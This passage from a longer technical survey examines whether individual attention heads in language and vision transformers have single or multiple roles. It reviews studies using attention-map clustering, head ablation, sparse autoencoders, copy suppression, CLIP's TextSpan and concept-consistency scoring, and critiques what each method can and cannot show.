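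Their method resembles the 2023 survey's but on a far larger scale. They treated each map as a 256-by-256-pixel image and trained a vision transformer called AP-MAE on 72 million of them. AP-MAE is trained to fill in maps with half their squares hidden, which forces it to learn the shapes that recur. They then used AP-MAE's summaries of the maps to sort the roughly 110,000 maps from each head into clusters of similar shape. This gave them a list of cluster labels for each prediction by the language model, with one label per head, or 720 labels for the smallest model and 1,920 for the largest. They trained a separate classifier to determine from this list alone whether the predicted token was correct.

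Half of the examples were correct, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The classifier was right 55% to 70% of the time, depending on the task. It did best at judging whether the largest model had correctly ended a line, and reached only 55% to 60% for names and text strings. Attention maps therefore contain information about correctness, even without the tokens. Some of that information may be about the input more than the model's reasoning, since difficult code could produce unusual maps whether or not the attention causes the errors.

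Katzy and colleagues tested this on 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong predictions by removing the heads that most influenced the classifier. In the best case, removing a small number of heads from the largest model gave a net gain of 271 correct line endings, or 13.6% of the 2,000. Removing several hundred of the most influential heads made every correct prediction wrong, whereas removing randomly chosen heads lowered accuracy gradually.

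The classifier evidently identified heads that matter, but it showed less about how they matter, because removing a few heads could help whether their patterns had counted towards a correct answer or a wrong one.

The number of clusters per head seems to offer a ready-made measure of how polysemantic a head's behaviour is. In the smallest model most heads had only a few clusters, while in the two larger ones some heads had far more. Katzy and colleagues suggest that these heads are becoming more specialised and may be able to handle a wider range of noisy inputs, but they could equally be called polysemantic.

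We can't use the cluster count to decide between these readings, because it only counts shapes. AP-MAE tolerates some movement of a pattern within the map, but it put two versions of the same square motif, at different scales, into different clusters. A head with one rule could therefore have many clusters. Conversely, a head that attends to the previous token for several unrelated purposes would produce the same diagonal line every time.

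### Training heads to cover different regions

If maps are hard to read because many heads attend to much the same places, training can make the heads attend to different places. *Efficient Self-Supervised Vision Transformers for Representation Learning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports this as a side effect of adding a training task in which the model had to match regions between two altered versions of an image. In the paper's example maps, the last layer's heads attended to more varied regions with the added task. Image classification accuracy also improved slightly.

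Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026) trained for such differences in *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*. They started from DINOv2, a training method without labels in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher network's output. For each training image, they chose a box at random, found the five of the last layer's 16 heads with the most attention inside it, and switched off the other 11. The student received the whole image and had to use only those five heads to match the teacher's output from the box alone. A second training objective used the five heads with the most attention outside the box and gave the teacher the image with the box blanked out.

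They measured the effect with two entropies, each scaled so that a completely even map scores 1. The average entropy of single heads fell from 0.884 to 0.749, so each head's attention became more concentrated. The entropy of the heads' averaged map barely changed, from 0.927 to 0.917, so as a group they still covered most of the image. Neither number would be enough alone, because if all 16 heads had narrowed to the same spot, both would have fallen.

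The maps also became better at outlining objects. Nozawa and colleagues averaged the last layer's CLS maps, counted every patch above the mean as object, and compared the result with the true outlines:

| Measure | DINOv2 | With both new objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Mean IoU, ImageNet-Segmentation | 63.7% | 67.3% |
| Mean IoU, PASCAL VOC | 58.1% | 60.7% |
| ImageNet classification, nearest neighbours | 81.7% | 80.3% |
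| ImageNet classification, linear classifier | 82.6% | 81.8% |

Either objective alone barely improved segmentation. Together they also helped a smaller and a larger model, though the smaller one gained only about one point. The small loss in classification may come from the test, which gives each image one label, usually for a large object near the centre. Heads that spread out over the frame are less suited to that test. Training also took almost twice as long.

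The new objectives seem to have made information easier to see in the maps without adding much information to the model. When Nozawa and colleagues trained a simple classifier to label each patch from the model's features, neither version had a clear advantage. Readable maps may still be worth losing a point of accuracy for anyone who wants to inspect a model.

But the heads mainly gained a preference for particular places. Averaged over the ImageNet validation images, different heads' maps were bright in different parts of the frame. In a photograph of doughnuts in a box, four of the heads each attended mainly to one doughnut, and another attended to the box. A head that prefers the lower left may attend to a doughnut there in one photograph and a shoe in the next, which would make it monosemantic by region and possibly polysemantic by behaviour. Nozawa and colleagues report that heads keep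 the specialisation by content that DINOv2 already had. The segmentation scores can't confirm this for any single head, because they are calculated by comparing the mask with an average of the heads.

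## The view that one role must hold across all inputs

Many language model researchers hold that a head is monosemantic only if one rule explains where it attends on all the inputs the model handles. In this strict behavioural sense, calling a head monosemantic is a claim about an enormous number of attention maps, nearly all of which nobody has looked at.

A handful of maps can't establish that a head has one role across all inputs. Suppose a head follows one rule on 99% of inputs and does something unrelated on the other 1%. The probability that n randomly chosen maps all show the rule is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 90% for 10 maps, 37% for 100 and 5% for 300. Someone who looked at ten maps would most likely call this head monosemantic. If each input is a single token, though, the head does something unrelated several times on every page of text.

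A few attention maps can do more to refute the claim that a head has a single role than to confirm it, since two plainly unrelated behaviours disprove it. Much of the evidence for this view therefore comes from heads that turned out to have more than one behaviour.

### Five million rows from one head

One such head is head 1.4 (layer 1, head 4) of a small language model with four layers, all of them attention layers. It first attracted interest in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, which traced how the model predicts the next argument name in a docstring. A docstring is a block of text that describes a Python function and repeats the names of its arguments. In some parts of the prompt, head 1.4 attended to the tokens just before the current one, and in others it acted as an induction head.

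In 2023 a team of researchers studied what the head does outside docstrings. They drew 5,000 random prompts from the model's training data of web text and code, and collected about 5 million rows of the head's attention matrices, which let them classify its behaviour token by token. They defined a few simple behaviours and labelled a row with one only if that behaviour accounted for at least 95% of the row.

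The most common label was for rows concentrated on a few tokens just before the current one. The next most common were for inactive rows, whose weight went to the tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text, and for rows that fitted no definition. The attending token alone was not enough to predict which behaviour the head would show.

The unclassified share was large, at about 87% for new lines indented by three spaces and for new lines indented by seven. The team believe that in most of these rows the head attended to an earlier new line with a bigger indentation, a consistent behaviour they hadn't defined. The 95% rule also excludes a row with 90% of its weight on the preceding tokens and 10% elsewhere. The unclassified share therefore measures what the definitions missed, which may include rows that follow a consistent rule.

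Behaviours that look different on an attention map might not affect the model's predictions, so the team tested three of them. For each, they wrote prompts in which the behaviour appears and the next token is obvious. They then replaced one row of the head's attention, at the token where the behaviour occurs, with a row that puts all its weight on the first token of the text. This nearly switches the head off at that token.

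| Behaviour | Prompts | Correct predictions | Mean probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93% → 25% | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| Attending to a new line with a bigger indentation | 50 | 100% → 4% | 0.55 → 0.11 |
| Attending to the preceding tokens | 50 | 100% → 80% | 0.87 → 0.40 |

Redirecting the head at any other token lowered the probability of the correct answer by less than 5 percentage points in the induction prompts and by a negligible amount in the others. So the model depends on head 1.4 for different things at different tokens.

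The percentages come from prompts the team built to bring out each behaviour, and the induction prompts used only three pairs of repeated tokens. The percentages show that each behaviour can matter, but not how often it does in ordinary text. The team made little progress explaining how the head's weights produce the three behaviours, so a broader rule might still cover two of them. The team suspects the model uses one head for several jobs because this saves parameters.

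### Browsing a head across many texts

HeadVis, which Luger and colleagues built at Anthropic, makes this kind of survey much quicker. The user picks a head with an extreme value from a scatter plot of all the model's heads, arranged by scores such as how much weight each head puts on the tokens an induction head would attend to. The user then browses the head's attention on passages from a large dataset, hovering over a token to see where it attends. For any pair of tokens, the tool can also break the attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the attending token and one at the attended token. It can break down what the head copies in the same way.

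The last step can explain attention that seems to make no sense. In a passage of verse, one head of the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The features showed that the head was doing induction on sounds, by matching the vowel sound at the end of the line and then copying the line break. This couldn't be ordinary induction, because the word "gleam" hadn't occurred before.

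Luger and colleagues also examined a head that earlier work had studied for its part in tracking line width, where it attends from each newline to a previous one. In other passages, the head attends between the pieces of years and long words. The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, splits the years from 1000 to 1999 after the first digit, and in "1776" the head attends from "776" to "1". In "interpretability", it attends from "ability" to "interpret". These three behaviours accounted for most of the examples they saw.

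Luger and colleagues tested whether the head handles years and long words through one behaviour, joining up what the tokenizer has split. They took the token pairs for which the head's output was largest and plotted the queries, keys and outputs separately. To show each long vector as a point on a flat plot, they used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In all three plots, the years, the split words and the newlines formed separate clusters. If the head treated years and split words alike, their points should have overlapped. Also, the features that the head's query and key weights treat most like a feature for years were all about years.

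They use these plots only to generate hypotheses. PCA picks directions by how much the vectors vary, but attention depends on the dot product of query and key. Suppose the queries for years are close to (5, 1), the queries for split words are close to (−5, 1), and all the keys are close to (0, 1). A plot of the queries shows two distant clusters, but every dot product is about 1, so the difference between the clusters has no effect on attention. A plot can also miss a real difference, because two behaviours may differ only in directions it leaves out. And since the plots include only pairs with large outputs, they can't show anything the head does weakly.

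Even a correct description of a behaviour may not predict exactly when it occurs. Luger and colleagues put one year after another into the same sentence and found that the head attends strongly from the last three digits to the 1 only for the years 1000 to 1986. It was natural to infer from the examples that the rule also held for 1987 to 1999. Nothing in the maps or the features indicated a limit, and nobody has explained it.

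Luger and colleagues conclude that a head's role across all kinds of text rarely matches the role a narrow task suggests. The line-width head also did things unrelated to the task. By contrast, a head known for selecting answers to multiple-choice questions seems to have a single, broader role, of which selecting answers is a special case. A narrow task can therefore make a polysemantic head look monosemantic, or make a monosemantic head's role look narrower than it is.

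### How common such heads are

Luger and colleagues picked the line-width head because its behaviours separated cleanly, and they say it is about as clean an example as they have found. Case studies chosen this way can't show how many heads have several roles. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) took a census of all 1,024 heads of the language model Mistral-7B as it processed passages from four novels. The paper is mainly about letting models use longer texts, and the census was a first step towards finding which heads attend to distant text.

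Oskin divided each head's attention weight among about a dozen operations. Many are defined by distance: attending to the token itself, the previous token, the tokens two to eight back, and so on, up to content words at least 65 tokens back. Others include attending to an earlier copy of the current token, attending to the start of a sentence, and induction. Oskin left out attention sinks, which received about 60% of all the weight.

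The median head put only 23% of its remaining weight on its best operation. Oskin classified one head as nearly pure, 18 as mixed and 1,005 as diffuse, and concluded that every head runs several operations at once.

This is not strong evidence that polysemantic heads are the norm, because one role can span several operations. A head that always attended to the latest verb would follow one rule, but its weight would be divided among several operations, depending on how far back the verb was. A head that averaged the last 64 tokens evenly would look just as mixed. When Oskin merged the operations into four families, 191 heads became nearly pure, all of them in the family of nearby tokens. The category of distant content words has the opposite problem, because it combines every reason a head might have for attending to a word far back.

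The share of a head's weight that goes to an operation also depends on how often the text contains a target for it. An induction head has no target unless the current token has appeared before. Oskin therefore also compared the attention on induction targets with the head's average attention at the same distance. One head in layer 19 gave these targets about 5 times the average, and about 20 times when the last two tokens matched rather than just the last one. Yet only 9% of its weight went to induction targets of any kind. Judged by its preferences, this head is much more specialised than its share of weight suggests.

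The census totals also can't distinguish a head that does four things in turn from one that does all four at once, whereas the row-by-row classification of head 1.4 could. Oskin counted all newlines as sinks, so the census would have missed the line-width head's newline behaviour and head 1.4's attention to indented lines. The novels used in the census contained no computer code, and Oskin didn't ablate the heads to find out which operations the model needed.

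A more direct test of the strict view is to write one rule for each head and see how well it predicts the head's attention. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had a language model write the rules as Python programs. The language model received a summary of a head's attention on short, simple stories and had to write a program that reproduces the attention matrix from the text alone. Hayes and colleagues then scored the programs on held-out stories with a form of IoU for weights, which adds up the smaller of the head's and the program's weights for each pair of tokens and divides the total by the sum of the larger ones.

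In GPT-2 Small, the program written for a head scored 46% on average. The best program from the whole collection scored 61% according to an appendix, or 69% according to the main text. In the larger Llama-3B, it scored 79% according to the main text. In all the models, a substantial fraction of heads scored below 60%.

A high score wouldn't prove that a head has one role, because a program can have branches. "If the token ends a year, do this; if it ends a word, do that" is one program, and it could describe the line-width head well. A high score can also come from the rows in which a head does almost nothing. Suppose a head puts all its weight on the first token in 90% of rows and attends elsewhere in the other 10%, when it is active. A program that always picks the first token describes nothing the head does when active, but it matches the head on 0.9 of the weight. In the other rows, the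 head and the program put their weight on different tokens, so both weights count toward the sum of larger values, and the score is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%.

Something like this seems to have happened, since a substantial fraction of GPT-2's heads were best matched by programs that attend mainly to the first token. Hayes and colleagues also replaced the heads' own attention with the programs, starting with the best matches. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, this did less damage than deleting the same heads. In TinyLlama, it made no difference until they had replaced about a quarter of the heads, which they took as a sign that the best-matched heads were largely attention sinks that the model could almost do without.

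### A head with one main role

Some heads come much closer to meeting the strict standard. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) say that head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small has one main role across the full range of the model's training text.

Earlier studies of narrow tasks had made this head look harmful. Given "Ben and Lucy sat down, and Lucy passed the salt to", the model should continue with "Ben". Several heads copy "Ben" to the output, but this one lowers its probability. McDougall and colleagues explain the behaviour as copy suppression. When earlier layers predict a token that already occurs in the text, the head attends to that occurrence and makes the token less likely. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict a second "love". The head attends to the first "love" and suppresses the prediction, which leaves more probability for "war".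 Copy suppression improves the model's predictions on average, even though it makes the right answer less likely when that answer is a repeated name.

The head attends to "Adobe" in one passage, "Beijing" in another and "cocaine" in a third. The attended tokens share no meaning, as with an induction head, but the model was about to repeat each one. An attention map doesn't show this, because it doesn't show what the model was about to predict.

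McDougall and colleagues first tested the account on a large collection of web text. They sampled from the 5% of predictions that the head affected most, which accounted for half of its benefit to the model. In 80% of the sample, the repeated token was among the model's ten most confident predictions before the head acted, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten tokens it suppressed most.

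They then examined the head's weights, which let them check every token in the vocabulary, including rare ones. In a simplified setting with one token at a time, 84.70% of tokens were among the ten most suppressed when the head attended to them. For 95.72% of tokens, predicting the token made the head attend to that token more than to any other. Many of the exceptions to suppression were function words such as "of" and "the".

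Finally, they removed everything the head does except copy suppression and measured how much of its effect remained. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another and is 0 when they are identical. If D_CS is the average divergence from the normal model when only copy suppression remains, and D_0 is the divergence when the head's direct contribution is replaced by its average, then

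effect explained = 1 − D_CS/D_0

The result was 76.9%, and it rose to 88.1% for the 1% of predictions on which the head mattered most.

These figures are high for a single rule tested on such varied text, but the 76.9% is less impressive because the same procedure gave more than 50% for many other heads in the last three layers. None of those heads scored as high as this one. The result also depends on the measure, since copy suppression accounts for 82% of the head's net effect on the model's loss but only 45% when helpful and harmful effects can't cancel out.

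In a stricter test, McDougall and colleagues recalculated the head's attention to each token using only how strongly the model was predicting that token. This preserved 25% of the head's effect. Counting related words such as "prison" and "prisons" together, and adjusting the scores separately for each token, raised it to 61%. They concluded that the head has other important functions. But in 39 of the 57 worst failures, the head was attending mostly to a capitalised word, which suggests that many of these were cases of copy suppression that the test had missed. The evidence supports one main role but does not rule out smaller ones.

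### Monosemantic within a domain

Someone who reads attention maps on a single task can reply that the label covers only that task. A head may be monosemantic relative to a domain, such as docstrings, if one rule explains its attention there, whatever it does on other inputs. If a model only ever receives one kind of input, as may be true of Bahador's model and chirp spectrograms, a rule that holds for that kind of input is enough.

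The post *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* examines two induction heads in a two-layer model and scores explanations of them only on predictions that follow certain tokens, chosen because induction is especially helpful there. The post notes that this is equivalent to testing a weaker hypothesis on all text, one that makes no claim about the remaining tokens. A label limited to certain tokens can therefore be true even if the head does something entirely different elsewhere.

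A claim limited to certain inputs can still be wrong about those inputs. Both heads' attention maps looked like textbook induction. Causal scrubbing tests an explanation by replacing the parts of the computation it treats as unimportant with values from unrelated text. If the explanation is right, the model should predict as well as before. The textbook account preserved only 35% of what the two heads contribute, while an account in which the heads also use the last few tokens and information from other first-layer heads preserved 86%. The maps showed roughly where the heads attend, but not everything that determines it.

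The choice of domain can also decide which label a head gets. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes a head in layer 16 of Llama 2-7B that is active on code and dormant on Wikipedia articles. Removing it makes the model clearly worse on code but has little effect on the articles, where the head attends mainly to the first token. Someone who tested it only on Wikipedia would conclude that it does nothing. Being dormant on some inputs doesn't make the head polysemantic, though. An induction head also has to attend somewhere when the current token hasn't appeared before, so it makes sense to count dormancy as the absence of a role and not as a second role.

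Other heads have a role that seems general but holds only for one subject. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) reports that the role of one head identified in earlier research didn't generalise well to datasets with more domains, and that the heads identified in that research were strongly related to geography.

Broad labels may hold across inputs more easily than specific ones. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) sorts the heads of two Qwen3 models into those that retrieve information from far back in a text and those that attend locally. The heads' retrieval scores stayed very similar from document to document, so one long text was enough to sort them. But the retrieval label doesn't specify what a head retrieves or why, so a head could keep it while serving several unrelated purposes.

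A label established on one task lets researchers predict what the head will do on new inputs of the same kind, provided that the examples behind the label were a fair sample. It can also help explain how the model performs that task. It doesn't show what else will change if someone removes the head. Removing the line-width head to study line breaks would also remove whatever it contributes to years and split words. A head that is active in another domain may also be playing a different role there. A researcher who knew head 1.4 only as an induction head and saw it active at an indented line might wrongly look for a repeated token.

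Nobody can test all inputs. McDougall and colleagues used web text, Oskin used novels, and Hayes and colleagues used simple stories, so even these broad studies establish labels only for the kind of text they used. McDougall and colleagues' analysis of the weights has the widest coverage, the whole vocabulary, but achieves it by simplifying the head's input. A label is therefore more useful if researchers state which texts it is based on. If a researcher calls a head "monosemantic on English novels", others know where to check the claim and where it hasn't yet been tested.

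## The view that a head should be judged by what it writes

Head 1.4 and the line-width head count as polysemantic mainly because they attend by several unrelated rules. Other researchers define a head's meaning by what its output vectors convey, because a head affects the rest of the model only through the vectors it adds. An attention map shows where a head reads, but two heads can read from the same place and write different things about it.

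### Same map, different output

Take an invented image with three patches: a red ball, a red brick and a silver coin. Two numbers describe each patch, the first for redness and the second for roundness, so the ball is (1, 1), the brick (1, 0) and the coin (0, 1). Three heads, P, Q and R, all give the CLS token the same weights: 0.6 on the ball, 0.3 on the brick and 0.1 on the coin. Their maps are identical, and so is the weighted mix of patches:

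0.6·(1, 1) + 0.3·(1, 0) + 0.1·(0, 1) = (0.9, 0.7)

The heads differ only in their OV circuits, the matrices W_V·W_O that turn this mix into an output. The last column of the table shows what the outputs would be if the ball were blue and the weights stayed the same.

| Head | Rows of W_V·W_O | Output | Output with a blue ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 0) and (0, 0) | (0.9, 0) | (0.3, 0) |
| Q | (0, 0) and (0, 1) | (0, 0.7) | (0, 0.7) |
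| R | (−1, 0) and (0, 0) | (−0.9, 0) | (−0.3, 0) |

Head P writes how red the attended patches are, head Q writes how round they are, and head R writes the opposite of what P writes. If all three have the same QK circuit, no number of attention maps will tell them apart.

GPT-2 Small's copy suppression head is a real counterpart of head R. It attends to the same names as the name-copying heads but makes the model less likely to predict those names.

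### Splitting outputs into features

A real head outputs hundreds of numbers, none of them labelled with a meaning such as "redness". Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues addressed this problem with sparse autoencoders in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds its input from a code that is much longer than the input but almost entirely zeros. Training it this way encourages each entry to stand for something that recurs in the data.

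The team trained one for each of GPT-2 Small's 12 attention layers. In each layer they joined the 12 heads' averaged value vectors end to end, which gives a vector z of 12 × 64 = 768 numbers, and the autoencoder approximates it as

z ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction (a feature), and each f is the strength of that feature on the current token. Most of the autoencoders had 24,576 features, of which 3 to 21 were active on an average token, depending on the layer.

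Because z is made of 12 slices, one per head, so is every feature. The length of a slice is a rough measure of how strongly that head writes the feature, and feature i's attribution to head k is

h(i, k) = ‖d(i, k)‖ / Σⱼ ‖d(i, j)‖

If a layer had three heads and a feature's slices had lengths 6, 2 and 2, the first head's attribution would be 0.6. A feature spread evenly over GPT-2's 12 heads would give each of them about 0.08.

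The features are imperfect. Replacing a layer's output with its reconstruction from the features preserved between 76% and 99% of what the layer contributes to the model's predictions. Two of the researchers inspected 30 randomly chosen features per layer and found a clear explanation for about 80% of them.

### All 144 heads of GPT-2 Small

Krzyzanowski then looked for a common theme among the ten features with the highest attribution to each head. All ten of head 6.9's features were induction features (layers and heads are numbered from 0). Head 8.1's ten features each copied an earlier preposition, such as "with" or "from".

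| The head's ten features | Heads | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All related | 14 | 9.7% |
| All related, with one or two exceptions | 8 | 5.6% |
| Two clear groups | 4 | 2.8% |
| More mixed than that | 118 | 81.9% |

The team's headline claim is that at least 90% of the heads are polysemantic. This figure is higher than the 81.9% in the last row because it counts every head outside the first row, or 130 of 144. That includes eight heads with only one or two exceptions. Counting those eight as monosemantic would lower the polysemantic share to 84.7%.

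The team say "at least" because ten features, like a few attention maps, can more easily show that a head has several roles than confirm that it has only one. Some of the 14 candidates may have an unrelated role further down the list, which would raise the figure.

But errors in the other direction are also possible, so 90% is not a strict lower bound. The team acknowledge that they may have missed themes that aren't obvious from ten features. They classed head 5.10 as polysemantic because its features respond to unrelated topics, but all ten raise the probability of words that suit the current topic, so one could call it a general "context" head. The number of heads that count as polysemantic therefore depends on how broadly a single role is defined.

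Two findings suggest that the features reflect something real. Krzyzanowski mostly didn't know which heads others had already studied, but his descriptions matched the known roles of several, including induction heads and heads that attend to the previous token. The team also tested one polysemantic head, 10.2, without using the autoencoders. Judging by its features, this head seemed to copy digits from earlier in a text and complete web addresses. The team wrote prompts for each task and removed the heads in layer 10 one at a time, and removing 10.2 hurt performance most on both tasks.

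### What two induction heads and a conjunction revealed

Researchers had wondered why models have so many heads that seem to do the same job. GPT-2 Small, for example, has two induction heads in layer 5. The top features of both heads included ones that predict a hyphen by induction. The strongest examples for head 5.1 all had several matching tokens before the hyphen, while those for head 5.5 usually had only one.

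This suggested that head 5.1 specialises in long prefixes and head 5.5 in short ones. Kissane and colleagues tested this on random repeated tokens, measuring how much attention each head gave to the token that induction would predict. When only one token matched, head 5.1 gave it less than 0.3 and head 5.5 gave it 0.7. Head 5.1 gave it more than 0.7 when the match was longer. They then took real examples of long matches and changed one earlier token so that only the last token still matched. Head 5.1's attention fell from 0.55 to 0.05, but head 5.5's was still 0.43.

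The confirmation came from attention weights. If the researchers had looked only at which token each head promotes, the two hyphen features would have seemed the same, because the heads differ in when they act. So judging heads only by their outputs can also hide a difference, the reverse of what happened with heads P and Q. The researchers acknowledge that the autoencoders don't explain the QK circuits, but here they used the features to decide what to look for in the attention maps.

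In another case, GPT-2 Small completes "Ben and Lucy sat down, and Lucy passed the salt to" with "Ben" by relying on information that heads in layers 5 and 6 write at the second "Lucy". Earlier researchers knew roughly what this information was for and called it a positional signal, but hadn't worked out what it encodes. The features suggested that it records whether the repeated name first came before or after "and".

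To test this, the team replaced the two layers' outputs at that token with outputs from altered sentences. In one version, they changed the names and added text at the start and in the middle, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". This preserved 93% of the layers' contribution to the model's preference for the right name. Changing only "and" to "alongside" preserved 43%.

### Describing CLIP's heads in words

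CLIP makes it easier to put a head's output into words. It turns images and captions into vectors in a shared space, where an image's vector should point in nearly the same direction as a fitting caption's vector. Apart from a normalisation step, the image vector is a sum of contributions from the model's components, so researchers can compare one head's contribution directly with a sentence's vector. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) used this comparison to describe heads.

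They first looked for the heads whose direct contributions to the image vector matter. When they replaced the direct contributions of all but the last four attention layers with averages, ImageNet accuracy hardly changed. So they described only the heads in those last four layers, 64 in the larger model they studied most closely.

Their algorithm, TextSpan, starts with a pool of 3,498 sentences about images, which ChatGPT wrote. For each head it proceeds as follows:

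1. Record the head's contribution to the image vector for many images.
2. Take the dot product of every sentence with every contribution, and pick the sentence whose dot products vary most from image to image.
3. Subtract that sentence's direction from the contributions and from the remaining sentences.
4. Repeat until the list is long enough.

Variation matters in step 2 because a sentence that matches every image equally well can't describe what the head distinguishes. Step 3 keeps the list from filling with paraphrases.

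For some heads, the first few sentences have an obvious theme. One head's list begins with a semicircular arch, an isosceles triangle and an oval, so Gandelsman and colleagues call it a shape head. Others have lists about colours, textures or places. Searches for similar images using a single head's output support these readings. Given the same photograph, a colour head found other images with black-and-white objects, while a counting head found images with two objects.

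The sentences also capture most of what the heads contribute. Gandelsman and colleagues replaced each head's contribution with the part that 60 of its sentences could express, and replaced everything else in the image vector with averages. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 75.25% for the intact model to 72.77%.

One test of the place labels used photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. CLIP often uses the background to guess the kind of bird, so it does badly on waterbirds over land. Replacing the direct contributions of the heads labelled as place heads with averages raised accuracy on the worst group from 47.7% to 72.9%. Doing the same to ten random heads gave 57.7% in the best of five attempts, so the labels had picked out heads that carry information about the background. In two other CLIP models, the gain over random heads was about five or six points.

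Some heads had no clear theme. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that such a head may have no single property, that the pool may lack sentences describing the head's property, or that several heads may have a coherent role only together. The head would be polysemantic only in the first case.

### The Concept Consistency Score

Gandelsman and colleagues read the lists and named the roles themselves. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) automated the naming with ChatGPT, using five heads labelled by hand as examples. Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025), in *Pruning the Paradox*, added a score for how well a head's sentences fit its label.

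For each head they take five TextSpan sentences, T₁ to T₅, and ask ChatGPT for a concept label C. Three other language models then judge whether each sentence fits the label. The Concept Consistency Score (CCS) is the number that fit:

CCS(h) = Σᵢ 1[Tᵢ fits C]

The term in brackets is 1 if all three judges agree that the sentence fits and 0 otherwise, so the score ranges from 0 to 5. The table gives the percentage of heads in the last four layers at each score for six CLIP models. "B" and "L" are the smaller and larger model sizes, the number after them is the patch size in pixels, and the last part of each model's name is the training data.

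| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/32, OpenAI | 2.1 | 6.2 | 16.7 | 27.1 | 31.2 | 16.7 |
| B/32, DataComp | 10.4 | 6.2 | 20.8 | 18.9 | 20.8 | 22.9 |
| B/16, OpenAI | 2.1 | 6.2 | 12.5 | 29.2 | 29.2 | 20.8 |
| B/16, LAION | 6.2 | 6.2 | 10.5 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 27.1 |
| L/14, OpenAI | 6.2 | 10.9 | 17.2 | 20.4 | 20.3 | 25.0 |
| L/14, LAION | 1.6 | 3.1 | 10.9 | 21.9 | 29.7 | 32.8 |

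Between a sixth and a third of the heads get a perfect score, well above the 9.7% of GPT-2 heads whose ten features were all related. This doesn't show that CLIP's heads are more specialised, because five matches are easier to get than ten, and the models and layers also differ. If 80% of the possible descriptions for a head fitted its label, five random draws would all fit 33% of the time, and ten would all fit 11% of the time.

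Madasu and colleagues then pruned heads by setting their attention weights to zero. In the B/16 model trained by OpenAI, pruning the heads that scored 5 lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small labelled photographs, from 68.2% to 51.7%. Pruning the heads that scored 0 or 1 lowered it only to 65.4%. Across six models and seven image datasets, pruning the high-scoring heads hurt performance more than pruning the low-scoring ones in 37 of 42 comparisons.

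This comparison favours the high scorers because there are more of them. In that B/16 model, ten heads scored 5 and four scored 0 or 1, and the high-scoring group was larger in all six models. Even so, pruning the low scorers did more damage in three of the six models on CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with fewer categories. On photographs of pets, pruning either group made both L/14 models slightly more accurate.

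A fairer test was to prune the same number of heads at random, excluding any that scored 5. Averaged over five random choices, this did less damage than pruning the high-scoring heads. The gap was smaller in the larger models, which may be because they have more heads that can replace one another.

The labels also carried some information. A B/16 model named the country where a photograph was taken with 22.8% accuracy, and pruning only its high-scoring heads labelled as location heads lowered this to 14.1%. Pruning heads labelled with unrelated concepts had little effect.

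### Choosing heads by attribute

One can also start from an attribute and look for the heads that write it. *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) does this in language models and in models that describe images. A language model has a direction for each word or word piece in its vocabulary, and moving its final vector along that direction makes the word more likely. The method approximates a head's outputs on many inputs with a few of these directions. It picks the direction that best matches all the outputs together, fits it, and repeats on what remains.

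The first five words for one head of the language model Mistral-7B were "British", "American", "European", "German" and "English". For another head, they were four digits and "five". Basile and colleagues find the heads for a chosen attribute by allowing only words for that attribute and ranking heads by how much of the variation in their outputs those words explain.

Basile and colleagues tested the ranking by reversing the sign of the chosen heads' outputs. In Mistral-7B, reversing eight of the 1,024 heads, chosen for country names, noticeably hurt its answers to trivia questions about countries. Other answers got worse more gradually. In LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, reversing 16 heads removed nearly all colour words from its captions, while a standard measure of caption quality stayed above 80% of its original value. The same method also worked for words about feelings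 and quantity. Multiplying the outputs of 32 heads by five raised the number of attribute words by more than 60%. Reversing random heads from the same layers, as a control, had little effect on the trivia answers.

Heads chosen for one task sometimes mattered for a related one. The heads chosen for two sets of digit images overlapped substantially, and reversing them also hurt recognition of traffic signs, many of which contain numbers.

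These results show that the chosen heads influence the attribute, but not that they are monosemantic. A head can rank high for both colours and countries, because each ranking uses only its own list of words. Reversing a head is also a stronger intervention than removing it. Removing a colour head would only stop it from making colour words more likely, whereas reversing it makes them less likely, which may partly explain why the captions lost their colours.

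### Who chooses the words

All these labels depend on choices made outside the model. TextSpan always returns the best-fitting sentences in its pool, even if none fits well. After a first look at the results, Gandelsman and colleagues asked ChatGPT for more sentences of the kinds they had found, such as sentences about colours. This gives a colour head more ways to look consistent, while a head for a property nobody thought of will look inconsistent. Basile and colleagues warn that an incomplete or noisy word list can also bias which heads their method selects.

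The scores also depend on the judge. Some of the heads that Madasu and colleagues list with a perfect score of 5 have labels that could fit any sentence in the pool. In one model, four of the 13 heads with perfect scores are labelled "Descriptions" or "Descriptive". A head labelled "Animals" also scored 5, although one of its sentences was about leopard print patterns. Elsewhere, the paper labels what appears to be the same head "Colors".

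Madasu and colleagues had one member of their team check 100 sentences against their labels. This person agreed closely with the language models used as judges, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) above 0.8. But the check tested only whether sentences fit the labels they had been given, not whether "Descriptions" was a sensible label.

### Writing a concept and computing the answer

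A correct label for a head's output doesn't establish how the model uses that output. Later layers may not use the information at all, even if the head writes it very reliably.

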